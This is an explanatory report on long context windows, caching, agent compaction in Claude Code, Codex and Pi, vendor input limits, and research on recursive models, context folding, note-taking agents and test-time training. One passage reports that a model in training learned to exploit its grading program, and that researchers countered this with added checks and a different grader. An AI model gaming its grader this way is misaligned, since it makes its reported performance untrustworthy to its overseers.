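| 21,000 tokens | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 9.3 s |
| 43,000 tokens | 0.782 | 0.763 | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 26.4 s |
| 85,000 tokens | 0.741 | 0.754 | 2.3 s | 0.7 s | 92.1 s |

The saved cache made answering from the full text up to 40 times faster. Keyword search was even faster, and at the largest size it also gave better answers. On SQuAD, preloading scored higher at every size, but by less than 0.01.

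On HotPotQA, the advantage of giving the model the whole collection shrank as the collection grew and then reversed, even though the questions draw on several documents and should favour that approach. Chan and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the known loss of accuracy on long inputs. They cite an effective context length, the length up to which a model stays accurate, of 32,000 tokens for this model, and the largest collection was more than twice that. The pattern may be different for the much stronger models of 2026.

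The paper's claim is more modest than its title suggests. Chan and colleagues recommend preloading for collections of "manageable size", such as a small company's internal documents or a call centre's reference material, and they expect longer windows to extend the range. Larger collections require a choice of what to preload. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (2025) describes a first step in which an algorithm picks the documents most likely to be relevant, for instance from records of past questions. This step is a form of retrieval that happens before the user asks a question.

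### A window for a whole working life

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come closest to claiming that larger windows would make these systems unnecessary. In a talk Sequoia Capital published in May 2025 as *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*, he described his ideal as "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". Every conversation, book and email in a person's life would go into the window, and nobody would retrain the model. Altman called other approaches a compromise, but said of his ideal, "We can't get there today."

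A trillion tokens is about a million times the usual context window of late 2026. If windows grew thirty-fold a year, they would reach that size in about four years, but the largest advertised window has not grown since April 2025. With standard attention, reading a trillion tokens would take about a trillion times as many comparisons as reading a million.

*Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) calls retrieval and splitting documents workarounds for the amount of computing that attention requires. Dangel's company, Subquadratic, is trying to remove that obstacle with models that compare only a small, selected share of token pairs, so the amount of computing grows in proportion to the length of the text. In June 2026 its SubQ 1.1 Small model found 98 per cent of single hidden facts in texts of 12 million tokens, although it had trained mostly on texts of a million. For RULER, a harder test that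 includes tracing chains of information through a text, the company reported a score only at 128,000 tokens.

Dangel expects longer windows to reduce the need for retrieval, which is a weaker claim than that they make these systems unnecessary. In November 2026 Subquadratic still offered its multi-million-token language model only as early access. The product it had on general sale read up to 384,000 tokens.

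Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that long context windows may give models much of what people gain by learning on the job. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and asked when a model could do the same. Amodei answered that training gives a model broad skills and the window lets it learn the particulars, since a million tokens "can be days of human learning". He thought the two together might be enough for most of what he expects from AI, but he wasn't sure.

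Amodei added that users of coding agents seldom complain about a lack of learning on the job. Patel suggested that code is unusual because the codebase already serves as a written memory of the work, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that the window supplied everything the model needed in this case, since a model can simply read a codebase that an engineer may take six months to get to know. Patel's point also weakens the strong claim, because a codebase on disk is a form of external memory, and the agent can skip those six months partly because earlier programmers wrote so much down.

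Patel also objected that windows had hardly grown for about two years and that users saw models get worse on very long inputs. Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem and said the difficulty was in inference, because the chips running a trained model have to hold the whole KV cache. He suggested that quality may fall when a company trains a model on shorter texts than it lets customers send. The largest windows have not grown since the interview, but this is only weak evidence against his view because he gave no date for longer ones.

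Epoch AI, which has examined the same idea in more detail, estimates that a million tokens holds only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, though several months of work might fit in 40 million tokens if text and audio were enough. It answers the objection that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words by arguing that a far longer window would need less compression, and that a model could use idle time to reorganise what it has taken in. But a model that rewrites its own notes in idle time is already running a kind of memory system, so even this defence of very long windows does not fully support the claim that they make such systems unnecessary.

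### The needs that a longer window leaves open

The argument is mainly about capacity, but even ten million tokens is small beside many companies' records. In "Beyond Naive RAG", the speaker compares people who declare retrieval dead to someone in 1999 who thought larger memory chips would replace hard drives. Even when everything fits, accuracy, cost, persistence and control remain open questions.

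People who hold this view respond to concerns about accuracy by saying that models are improving, and Anthropic cited a leading score for Opus 4.6 on a recall test at a million tokens. In response to concerns about cost, they point to caching, which Google says reduces the price of using its Flash model to about a quarter of the normal rate.

Proponents of this view reply that a program can provide persistence by saving everything and loading it again next time. The storage would still be outside the model, but it could be a plain archive with no summaries or search. With a saved KV cache, the model would not have to read the archive again. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) proposes that many users share one cache of a public document, since loading it produces the same answer as rereading the text. But a cache works only with the model that made it, so each new model would have to read the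 archive from the beginning.

Control partly means being able to show where an answer came from. Alex Bowcut, head of engineering at Sphere, which automates tax compliance, explains in TWIML AI's *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) that the company needs the correct legal citation for every conclusion. A long window can help with this, and Johnson reports that NotebookLM links its answers to the exact passages in a user's documents. Corrections are harder once a program has saved a cache, because the keys and values of later tokens depend on the earlier text. If a document changes, the program must rebuild the cache, at least from the changed passage onwards, before the change reaches the model.

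Johnson is enthusiastic about long windows but still expects people to choose what goes into them. He thinks organisations may do better if they hire archivists to select and annotate the material the model reads.

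## The view that a window of any size has to be managed

An agent's input grows with each tool call, and much of the added text stops being useful once the agent has acted on it. Many engineers who build agents therefore expect to keep choosing what the model reads, however large windows become. Anthropic's applied AI team made this case in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published in September 2025.

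### A limited budget of attention

The team uses "context engineering" to mean deciding, before each call, which tokens the model should read. The older term, "prompt engineering", means wording instructions well, which was most of the work when a model answered one question at a time.

The case for managing a window of any size rests on context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its input gets longer, even when the input fits in the window. Anthropic's team says all models show it to some degree. Each added token uses a little of what the team calls the model's "attention budget", so context is a finite resource with diminishing returns. An agent should therefore get the smallest set of useful tokens that is likely to produce the right result. That set may still be long, because the agent needs enough instruction to behave as intended.

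The team expects irrelevant text to cause problems in context windows of every size "for the foreseeable future", at least when people want the best performance from an agent.

It offers two main explanations for context rot. Attention has to compare far more pairs of tokens in a long text, and the team thinks this makes it harder for the model to keep track of them. Models also train on more short texts than long ones, so they get less practice at connecting distant passages. The first explanation is loose, because the model makes all the comparisons at any length, so their number alone doesn't explain why answers get worse. The second is more concrete, but it also suggests that developers can address the problem by training models on longer texts. Dario Amodei made a similar point in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. If he is right, the team's forecast could prove wrong as training improves.

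Anthropic has expressed both views. In March 2026 it told customers that a million-token window made lossy summaries and context clearing unnecessary. A month later, in Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar wrote that context rot has a "slight impact on performance" and advised people to start a new session for each new task. That advice applies even to sessions that fit easily in the window.

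### How an agent compacts its history

Compaction replaces the history of a running task with a shorter version so that the work can continue. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, counts the tokens, decides when to compact, prompts a model for a summary and puts together the next input.

A hypothetical coding agent has spent an afternoon moving an online shop to a new payment service, and its input has reached 400,000 tokens. Standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000, messages between the user and the agent 60,000, and tool results 330,000. The tool results are mostly file contents, test logs and search results.

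The harness first has to decide when to act. By default, Claude Code compacts at about 967,000 tokens on models that run with a million-token window, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, so it would not compact this session. Users can set any threshold from 100,000 tokens to a million, or compact immediately with a command. Other makers leave wider margins. Docker sets its agent to compact at 90 per cent of the window, and Coder sets its agent, Mux, to compact at 70 per cent. Some margin is necessary because the model that writes the summary usually has to read the history first. OpenAI, for instance, requires that the history sent to its compaction service still fit in the model's window.

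The harness then has the model write the summary. Anthropic's team says that Claude Code sends the model the message history and has it keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, while dropping redundant tool output. *Context Compaction*, an outside reading of Claude Code's program, describes a nine-section form that the model has to fill in. The first three sections cover the user's original request, the main technical ideas, and the files the agent has read or edited. The program removes images before it requests the summary.

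Anthropic's team recommends that engineers who write their own summarising instructions test them on long records of complex work. It advises them to make sure first that the summary captures everything relevant, and only then to trim anything unnecessary.

After the summary, Claude Code restores some of the agent's working material. According to Anthropic's documentation, it rereads up to five files that it has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its location. Claude Code also reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md, a file of developers' standing instructions for the agent. It restores any skills in use (sets of instructions for particular kinds of work), but shortens the long ones and may drop the oldest.

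Reloading the main instruction file avoids the problem in Du's example, where several rounds of summarising removed a rule against touching the production database, because rules in that file never pass through a summary. Rules that apply only to certain folders or files are summarised, since Claude Code adds them to the message history when the agent opens a matching file. Anthropic advises developers to move any rule that must survive into the main file.

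Finally, the agent resumes work. *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, another outside analysis of the program, published on barazany.dev, describes an instruction to continue without acknowledging or recapping the summary, given to agents that were working unsupervised when compaction began.

If the user compacted the payment task at this point, the model might write a 5,000-token summary and the program might reload five files of 4,000 tokens each. With the standing instructions, the next call would start at about 35,000 tokens instead of 400,000.

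### Three designs compared

Pi, a coding agent from the company Earendil, keeps the recent conversation when it compacts, whereas Claude Code restores recent files. According to Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), Pi leaves about the last 20,000 tokens unchanged, usually 5 to 20 turns, and summarises everything before them. In the payment example, Pi would also resume at about 35,000 tokens if its summary were the same length. The model would have the exact wording of the latest exchanges but might need to reopen files.

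Pi requests the summary separately, instructing the model to act as a summarising assistant instead of a programmer and to cover the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next. Because the request doesn't build on the existing conversation, Pi can use a different model for it at no extra cost. The summary is plain text, so users can read it and switch models afterwards.

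OpenAI's Codex, also a coding agent, can compact its history in two ways. *The Context Window Gap*, an outside guide to Codex, describes the first, in which the model writes a readable "handoff summary" that replaces the original history. Users can substitute their own summarising instructions in a settings file. *Context Compaction Deep Dive*, from the same site, describes the second, in which Codex sends the history to OpenAI's servers and gets back an encrypted item.

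OpenAI sells the encrypted method to other developers too. OpenAI's *Compaction* tells them to set a threshold, 200,000 tokens in its sample program. If the input passes the threshold, the server compacts it during the call, adds the encrypted item to its reply, drops older context and continues. The developer can then delete everything before the latest encrypted item. A developer who wants more control can send a full window to a separate service, which returns a compacted one that may include some of the original messages as well as the encrypted item.

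OpenAI says that the item carries forward key "state and reasoning" but that people aren't meant to interpret it. *Context Compaction Deep Dive* suggests it probably preserves more than a written summary could, such as data about tool use. Only OpenAI's servers can decrypt the item, so this is a guess, and users cannot check what it left out or correct a mistake.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
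| Form of the compacted history | Readable summary | Readable summary or encrypted item | Readable summary |
| Restored or kept with it | Up to five recent files, main instruction file, skills | With the server method, possibly some earlier messages | About 20,000 tokens of recent conversation |
| How users can steer it | Add a focus to the compact command, or summarise only part of the conversation | Replace the instructions for the readable summary | Replace the whole method with an extension |

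Compaction also interferes with prompt caching, because a provider can reuse the KV cache only for text that matches the start of an earlier call. After compaction, the instructions and tool descriptions still match, but the summary that follows them is new. The model also has to reprocess the recent turns that Pi keeps word for word, because they now come after different text. Earendil has Pi check the length only at the end of a turn, so the many calls within a turn can use the cache. Pi compacts in the middle of a turn only if a call overflows the window.

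### Deleting old tool results

In the payment example, more than four fifths of the history consists of tool results. Tool-result clearing deletes the old ones and leaves everything else unchanged. Anthropic's team calls it one of the safest and lightest forms of compaction, because an agent rarely needs the raw output of a call it made long ago. Clearing all but the latest 40,000 tokens of results would reduce the history to 110,000 tokens. A summary would make it much shorter but would reword the messages between the user and the agent.

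OpenCode, another coding agent, works this way before it summarises. According to *Context Compaction Deep Dive*, it protects the most recent 40,000 tokens and removes older results only if doing so frees more than 20,000, because smaller clean-ups aren't worth the overhead. Part of that overhead is probably the loss of cached work, since deleting something in the middle of a history forces the model to reprocess everything after it.

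Claude Code can recover text it has removed from the window. According to *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* (decodeclaude.pages.dev), it saves large tool results to disk and leaves a reference in the window. Recent results remain in full, and the agent can open an older one if it needs it. MemGPT similarly moved text out of the window but kept it searchable.

A person can sometimes manage the window better than any automatic rule. Suppose Claude reads five files and then tries a repair that fails. Shihipar recommends rewinding the session to the point just after Claude read the files and explaining what went wrong. This keeps the files in the window and removes the failed attempt. If the user only types a correction, the failed attempt stays in the window and can distract the model for the rest of the session.

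### Keeping text outside the window

Other methods slow the growth of the history. One is to have the agent write notes to a file as it works and read them back later. Anthropic's team gives the example of Claude playing the video game Pokémon over thousands of steps. The agent tracked its training, noting for instance that its Pikachu had gained 8 levels towards a target of 10 over the last 1,234 steps. It also drew maps and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents, although nobody had told it how to organise its notes. When its context was reset, it read the notes and carried on.

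An agent that keeps notes in a file has to judge what to record before it knows what it will need, just as it does when it writes a summary. Besides saving space in the window, notes let the agent record a fact while the evidence is still in its context, and a later summary can't alter the file. People can also open the file and correct it.

Another method is to load text only when the agent needs it. The agent starts with file paths, saved database queries or web links and uses its tools to open what looks relevant. It can keep most of a large file out of the window by running a command that shows only the first or last lines. Names, locations and dates help it choose. For example, a file called test_utils.py in a folder of tests probably has a different purpose from one in the main program. This is a form of retrieval in which the agent searches the files itself, so it finds the current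 version, whereas an index built in advance may be out of date.

Searching this way is slower, and an agent with poor tools can waste much of its window on fruitless searches. Claude Code therefore combines the two approaches, loading CLAUDE.md into the window at the start and searching for other files as it works. Anthropic's team thinks a mixture may suit legal and financial work especially well because the documents change less often.

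The same idea applies to tool descriptions, which can take up a lot of space. *The Context Window Gap* estimates that a developer who connects Codex to GitHub, Slack, Jira and a database can add more than 100,000 tokens of descriptions to every call. Newer versions of Codex can search for a tool's description when they need it, and Claude Code loads only the names of such tools at the start. The core instructions take up only 4,200 tokens in the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

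Agents can also hand work to sub-agents, each with its own empty window. A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens to answer a question, but it returns only a short report, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If six sub-agents had done 180,000 tokens of searching in the payment example and returned 1,500 tokens each, the main agent's history would be 229,000 tokens instead of 400,000.

Shihipar suggests a test for when to use a sub-agent: "will I need this tool output again, or just the conclusion?" When a sub-agent searches a codebase or checks finished work, the main agent usually needs only the conclusion. This saves context, but the main agent sees none of the evidence behind the report unless it repeats some of the work. Anthropic's team says that a main agent with several sub-agents did substantially better than a single agent on complex research, which often divides into questions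 that different agents can pursue at the same time.

### Limits below the advertised window

Vendors have kept these methods as windows have grown, and some limit sessions to well below the advertised size. In July 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol with a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but its release notes for version 0.144.6 of Codex, dated 18 July, set the limit there at 272,000 input tokens, down from 372,000 in the previous version. *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* adds that Codex reserves another 128,000 tokens for output. The total of 400,000 is the same as OpenAI had announced for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

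*The Context Window Gap* describes a further 5 per cent safety margin, which leaves about 258,400 tokens for instructions, tool descriptions and the history. Some users got the new limit before the release. According to a complaint on GitHub, the usable input fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400 on 13 July without notice.

Users can't reliably undo the change by editing a setting or keeping an old version. Codex decides when to compact using a limit stored on the user's computer, but OpenAI's servers can override that limit and reject longer requests. OpenAI can therefore change the limit without releasing a new version, and the July figure may not apply to the GPT-6 models.

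Anthropic lets users choose the threshold at which Claude Code compacts a conversation. In November 2026 its documentation still gave the default for million-token models as 967,000 tokens. Early in December, Claude Code began to offer a lower threshold. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's notes, lists fixes in version 2.1.335 for a "one-time auto-compact prompt" and for sessions that had gone back "from the 400K auto-compact window to 1M".

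In *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, software developer Ryan Spletzer (2026) reports getting the offer after an update. He treats 400,000 tokens as a budget and the other 600,000 as headroom for an occasional giant log file or long investigation. He tries to stay below 200,000 and would rather avoid automatic compaction. He suggests breaking large jobs into smaller ones for sub-agents, perhaps running on cheaper models.

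### Accuracy or cost

These limits are uncertain support for Anthropic's argument, because a vendor may cap the input to save money. The companies that know the models best do choose not to fill the windows, but a cap set to save money is little evidence of how well a model handles long inputs.

There is good reason to suspect that cost explains the cap in Codex. The cap matches the point at which OpenAI doubles the input price on its paid API for developers, for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On GPT-5.6 the output price also rises by half, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. ChatGPT subscribers don't pay these rates when they use Codex, so OpenAI bears the expense of their long sessions. Eric Traut, who works on Codex, wrote in a GitHub discussion that a window of around a million tokens would require work on the servers and capacity planning. *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K,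 or 400K?* warns against reading his remark as the official reason for the July cut, and the match with the price boundary doesn't prove that cost was the motive either.

Anthropic's products also show signs of cost control. On 30 October Anthropic (2026) extended a feature called idle compaction to more versions of Claude Code. If a user leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, the program prepares a summary, but uses it only if the prompt cache has expired when the user returns. An expired cache raises the price of reading the full history again but doesn't affect how well the model reads it, so accuracy can't explain this condition.

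Anthropic also sells the same model with different context windows. Its *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Opus 4.8 in the chat service, although the model has a million in Claude Code. The lower number therefore can't be a limit of the model itself.

The 400,000-token offer is harder to explain by cost alone. Among Anthropic's million-token models, only Haiku 5.5 still carries a surcharge on long inputs, so the threshold doesn't match a price boundary, and customers who pay by the token spend more in a long session. Cost may still matter for subscribers, whose fixed fees have to cover the computing. Spletzer believes the lower threshold both reduces the cost of each turn and keeps the model out of the range where its work gets worse.

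*The Context Window Gap* defends OpenAI's cap as "sensible engineering". It cites cost and context rot, and also argues that summaries become less reliable in very long sessions, so it is better to compact sooner. The article does not measure summaries made at different lengths. Shihipar makes a related point, that context rot leaves the model "at its least intelligent point when compacting". But he concludes that a million-token window gives users more time to choose a good moment to compact and to tell the model what they plan to do next. An automatic summary is made without knowing the user's plans, so after a long debugging session it may leave out a separate warning that the user wanted to fix afterwards.

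Some Codex users were angry about the smaller limit. The complaint on GitHub called it a "severe regression", and people discussed whether professional work needs a million tokens in *1 Million Context to enable professional workloads*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. On a large project, a low limit can turn the rereading of files after compaction that Martin Alderson described into a loop. Claude Code reports a similar failure with the error message "Autocompact is thrashing". According to Anthropic's December notes, as reproduced by Releasebot, the message now identifies CLAUDE.md or a similar file if it is the largest thing in the window.

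One developer in the forum thread had come to doubt that a larger window was always the solution. His team had measured long Codex sessions and found single turns of more than 200,000 input tokens in which the agent was essentially checking on work elsewhere. The model was repeatedly processing the record of finished jobs. He argued that a million-token window would postpone compaction but also let more of that record build up. He wanted benchmarks to report the largest input an agent needs for each task it completes, as well as the largest input a model can accept.

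## The view that models should learn what to keep

Engineers write the compaction rules in today's coding agents, and they have to guess what an unfinished task will need. A larger window delays that guess but doesn't make it more accurate. Some researchers therefore want to train models to choose for themselves what to read and remember.

The view has two forms. In one, the model controls which parts of a text it opens, when it writes notes and what it drops, and whatever it keeps is still text. In the other, reading changes the model's weights, so the knowledge can remain after the text has left the window. Agents built on the first form can compete with much larger models on some tasks, while research on the second still uses small models.

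### A model that calls itself

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) objects that compaction is suitable only when some early details can safely be discarded, which is not the case when an answer depends on almost every line. The paper's method keeps the long text out of the context window from the start.

Suppose a user has a file of 100,000 customer questions and wants to know which kind is most common.

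1. A program stores the file as a variable in a Python session. The model receives the user's request, the length of the file and an explanation of how to reach it.
2. The model writes a few lines of code, perhaps to print the first 20 entries. The program runs the code and returns a shortened version of the output.
3. Once the model knows the format, it writes a loop that cuts the file into pieces and sends each piece to a language model for labelling. The labels go into another variable, outside the first model's window.
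4. The model writes code to count the labels, and the program returns the result to the user.

The models that label the pieces can have their own Python sessions and call further models, which makes the method recursive. Only code and shortened output enter the first model's window. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token window has room for about 136 steps, and a single step can start thousands of calls. An agent that delegates to sub-agents also saves space, but it usually has to write out each task, so it can assign only a few.

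In the main tests, GPT-5 ran the process and the cheaper GPT-5 mini handled the pieces. One task involved answering questions about program code, and another required facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a list and combining the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires considering nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | Code, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | Documents, 6 to 11 million | OOLONG, 131,000 | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 |
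|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The OOLONG-Pairs text would fill only about an eighth of GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 scored close to zero when it read the text directly, so a larger window would not have helped. The recursive version did far better because it could spread the comparisons over many calls.

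The document results support recursion less strongly. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored higher than any recursive version when it could search the documents in a file. Most of the gain on that task seems to come from leaving the text outside the context window. The compaction baseline was also rather weak, because the researchers saved money by using the small GPT-5 nano to write the summaries.

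Extra calls do not always cost more. A recursive run on the documents cost $0.99 on average, while GPT-5 mini would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75 just to read them all. On OOLONG, however, a recursive run cost $0.43 and GPT-5 alone $0.14. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Its programming errors also spread to the models it called, and its OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 when it could use a second level of calls. The test software was slow because it made calls one after another. The researchers expect parallel calls to fix this but left them for later work.

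Much of this behaviour came from written instructions. The researchers gave the models worked examples, which improved results on OOLONG even when the examples were unrelated to the task. On the mathematics problems in LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning, GPT-5.2's score fell from 26 per cent to 5.6 per cent when the model worked recursively, and rose to 32 per cent only after the researchers added hints about how to split the problems.

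Training can replace some of this guidance. The researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate about 1,000 recursive runs by Qwen3-Coder. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent, although the training examples came from a different benchmark. It also ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

### Folding away finished work

Context folding applies a similar idea to an agent's own history. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two extra commands. The agent uses "branch" to start a separate line of work on a subtask, and "return" to end the branch and write a short message about the outcome. The program then removes every step of the branch from the history and keeps the message.

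An agent looking for an obscure research paper might open a branch to check one candidate, read 30 web pages there, and return two sentences. A threshold-based summary can interrupt such a search halfway through, whereas folding waits until the subtask is finished. The program can also reuse the KV cache from before the branch, so the model does not have to reprocess the earlier history.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursion as a stack of frames, one for each unfinished subproblem, in which the model reads only the top frame. Sun and colleagues kept the stack shallow by not letting a branch open another branch. A branch, unlike a new frame, starts with the main history in its context.

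The team trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. A correct result earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but this was too little guidance. Agents did bulky work in the main history, or finished a subtask and carried on in the same branch. The researchers added three penalties:

- Once the main history passed half the window, its tokens lost 1 point each, apart from those in turns that opened a branch.
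- If GPT-5 nano judged that a branch had strayed from its assignment, every token in it lost 0.2.
- Tokens in a failed tool call lost 1.

They used ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B model with a 32,768-token window and up to ten branches. For comparison, they trained one agent that kept its full history in a window ten times as large and another that summarised its history whenever the smaller window filled up.

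| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, trained | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, trained | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, untrained | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, trained without the penalties | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, trained with the penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The untrained folding agent did worse than an untrained agent with the full history, which scored 47.8 and 55.2 per cent, so the commands alone were not enough. With training, folding was clearly ahead on research questions, but on software it led the full history by only 0.6 points, or three of 500 problems. The trained agent made nearly twice as many tool calls on the research questions as the full-history agent (19.2 against 10.2), so part of its advantage may have come from searching more. GPT-5, a stronger model, kept its full history and scored 79.3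 and 71.8 per cent.

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) identifies a difficulty in training a model to shorten its own history. A summary determines what the agent reads next, so when training changes how the agent writes summaries, it also changes the situations in which the agent has to act. *FoldAct* scores summaries separately from other actions to make learning more stable, and reports training about five times as fast.

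### Training a small model to take notes

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens without ever holding more than 20,000 tokens in its context window. The model can search by meaning or by exact words, open a range of lines, and write a note at any time. When the window fills up, the program clears the history but keeps the notes.

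Prompting did not produce useful notes. GPT-5.5 wrote none in a test of 337 questions, although its instructions described the tool for writing them. In 12,000 trial runs, GLM-5.3, a much larger open model, never wrote a set of notes that met the researchers' rules. Every window except the last had to contain a note, each run could have at most four notes, no two notes could be nearly the same, and each note had to follow some new work.

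In the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate about 6,000 edited runs by GLM-5.3. The researchers collected mostly correct runs, then had GLM-5.3 go back and insert notes on what it had found, which mistakes to avoid and what to do next.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of

R = λ_F F + F × (Y + λ_M M + λ_C [1 − (Y − p)²]).

F is 1 if the answer has the right format and shows no sign of cheating, and 0 otherwise. Because F multiplies everything in the brackets, a badly formed answer scores 0. Y is 1 for a correct answer, M is 1 if the notes follow the rules, and p is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The λ terms set how much each part counts. The last part rewards honest confidence, so a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence gets 0.19 of that reward, and one given with 0.1 confidence gets 0.99.

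The model attempted each question 16 times, and training favoured the attempts with above-average rewards. Every token in an attempt received the same credit, so a correct answer in the third window also reinforced a note written in the first.

At test time the program folded the history and kept any work done since the last note. If an answer had low confidence, the program went back to an earlier note and had the model try again. The test had 4,708 questions.

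| System | Correct answers | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B agent, untrained | 36.9% | $37 |
| Qwen3-8B agent, reinforcement learning only, no retries | 57.5% | $23 |
| MEMENTO | 67.8% | $48 |
| GLM-5.3 agent | 69.3% | $448 |
| GLM-5.3 reading the whole book | 74.3% | $1,270 |
| GPT-5.5 reading the whole book | 56.7% | $2,577 |

MEMENTO cost about a cent per question. GLM-5.3 was more accurate with the whole book in its window, but cost about 27 cents per question. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less informative because the researchers used its commercial price but estimated the other costs from server rental, tested it on at most 100 questions from each collection, and gave it a 232,000-token window, which was too small for the longest books.

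When the researchers limited the trained model to one window, so that notes could not carry its work forward, it still scored 58.6 per cent. Folding raised the score to 66.9 per cent, and retries raised it to 67.8. Most of the gain over the untrained model therefore came from learning to search and answer better rather than from notes. Retries used 43 per cent of the tokens but added only about one point, because by the end of training the model was confident in most of its wrong answers.

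The model needed both stages of training to write useful notes. With reinforcement learning alone, it almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps because its early notes were too poor to earn any reward. With imitation learning alone, it cleared its context window too often and scored 42.4 per cent with folding.

### Whether the skill carries over to new work

A model trained with a reward learns to do whatever scores well in training, which may be of little use elsewhere. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues saw this early on, when their model learned to exploit the program that graded its answers. They added checks for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length, and used a different grader for the final test. The rules for valid notes also measure quality only indirectly, because a note can be new and well placed but still useless.

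There is some evidence that what models learn transfers to tasks similar to those they trained on. MEMENTO scored 64.9 per cent on a set of book questions left out of its training. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with at most ten branches, but it opened about 33 on average when they combined 50 easy questions into one. After Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model to find two hidden passages in up to 64,000 tokens, it was also better at finding eight in up to a million.

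These cases involve longer or slightly different versions of familiar tasks. Nobody has tested MEMENTO on software or web research, and Sun and colleagues took their training and test research questions from the same benchmark. If GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3 failed because they had not trained with this note tool, a model that learns one set of tools may need more training to use another. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend training the model and the harness together.

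Their results do not prove that every model needs such training. Claude kept useful notes during its long Pokémon game without being told how to organise them. GPT-5.5 might have done better with a different harness.

### Learning on the job

Notes and folding help a model finish a task, but Dwarkesh Patel is more concerned that it starts the next one no better than before. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, and they did not improve with repeated feedback as his human editors had.

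Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once, fails and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

He found that models do learn within a session. If he rejected a paragraph and showed the model his own version, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He doubts that compaction can preserve it, because much of what the model has learned is hard to put into words. Even in programming, Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

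Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining knowledge and skills after its release without losing old ones. Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. In a later post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, in December 2025, he expected companies to release partial versions of continual learning in 2026 but thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

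His evidence is one person's experience with the models of early 2025 on work that depends heavily on taste. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, but nobody had made it easy to use. He thought something else held the models back in most other work, such as programming. He agreed that models learn less from each example than people do and are worse at telling whether they have done well.

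### Writing the text into the weights

Test-time training attacks the problem more directly. It continues to train the model on whatever it is reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a model whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it predicts each next token and measures its error. After every 1,000 tokens, the program changes the weights slightly so that the same text would have been easier to predict:

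Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over the batch).

Wᵢ₋₁ is the set of weights before the update, ℓₜ the error on token t, ∇ℓₜ the direction of change that increases the error fastest, and η the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. By the end, the early pages have left the window but still influence the model through its weights.

Ordinary training does not prepare a model for this, so the researchers included the whole procedure in training. They let the model update itself on a text, measured how well it predicted along the way, and adjusted its starting weights to improve those predictions.

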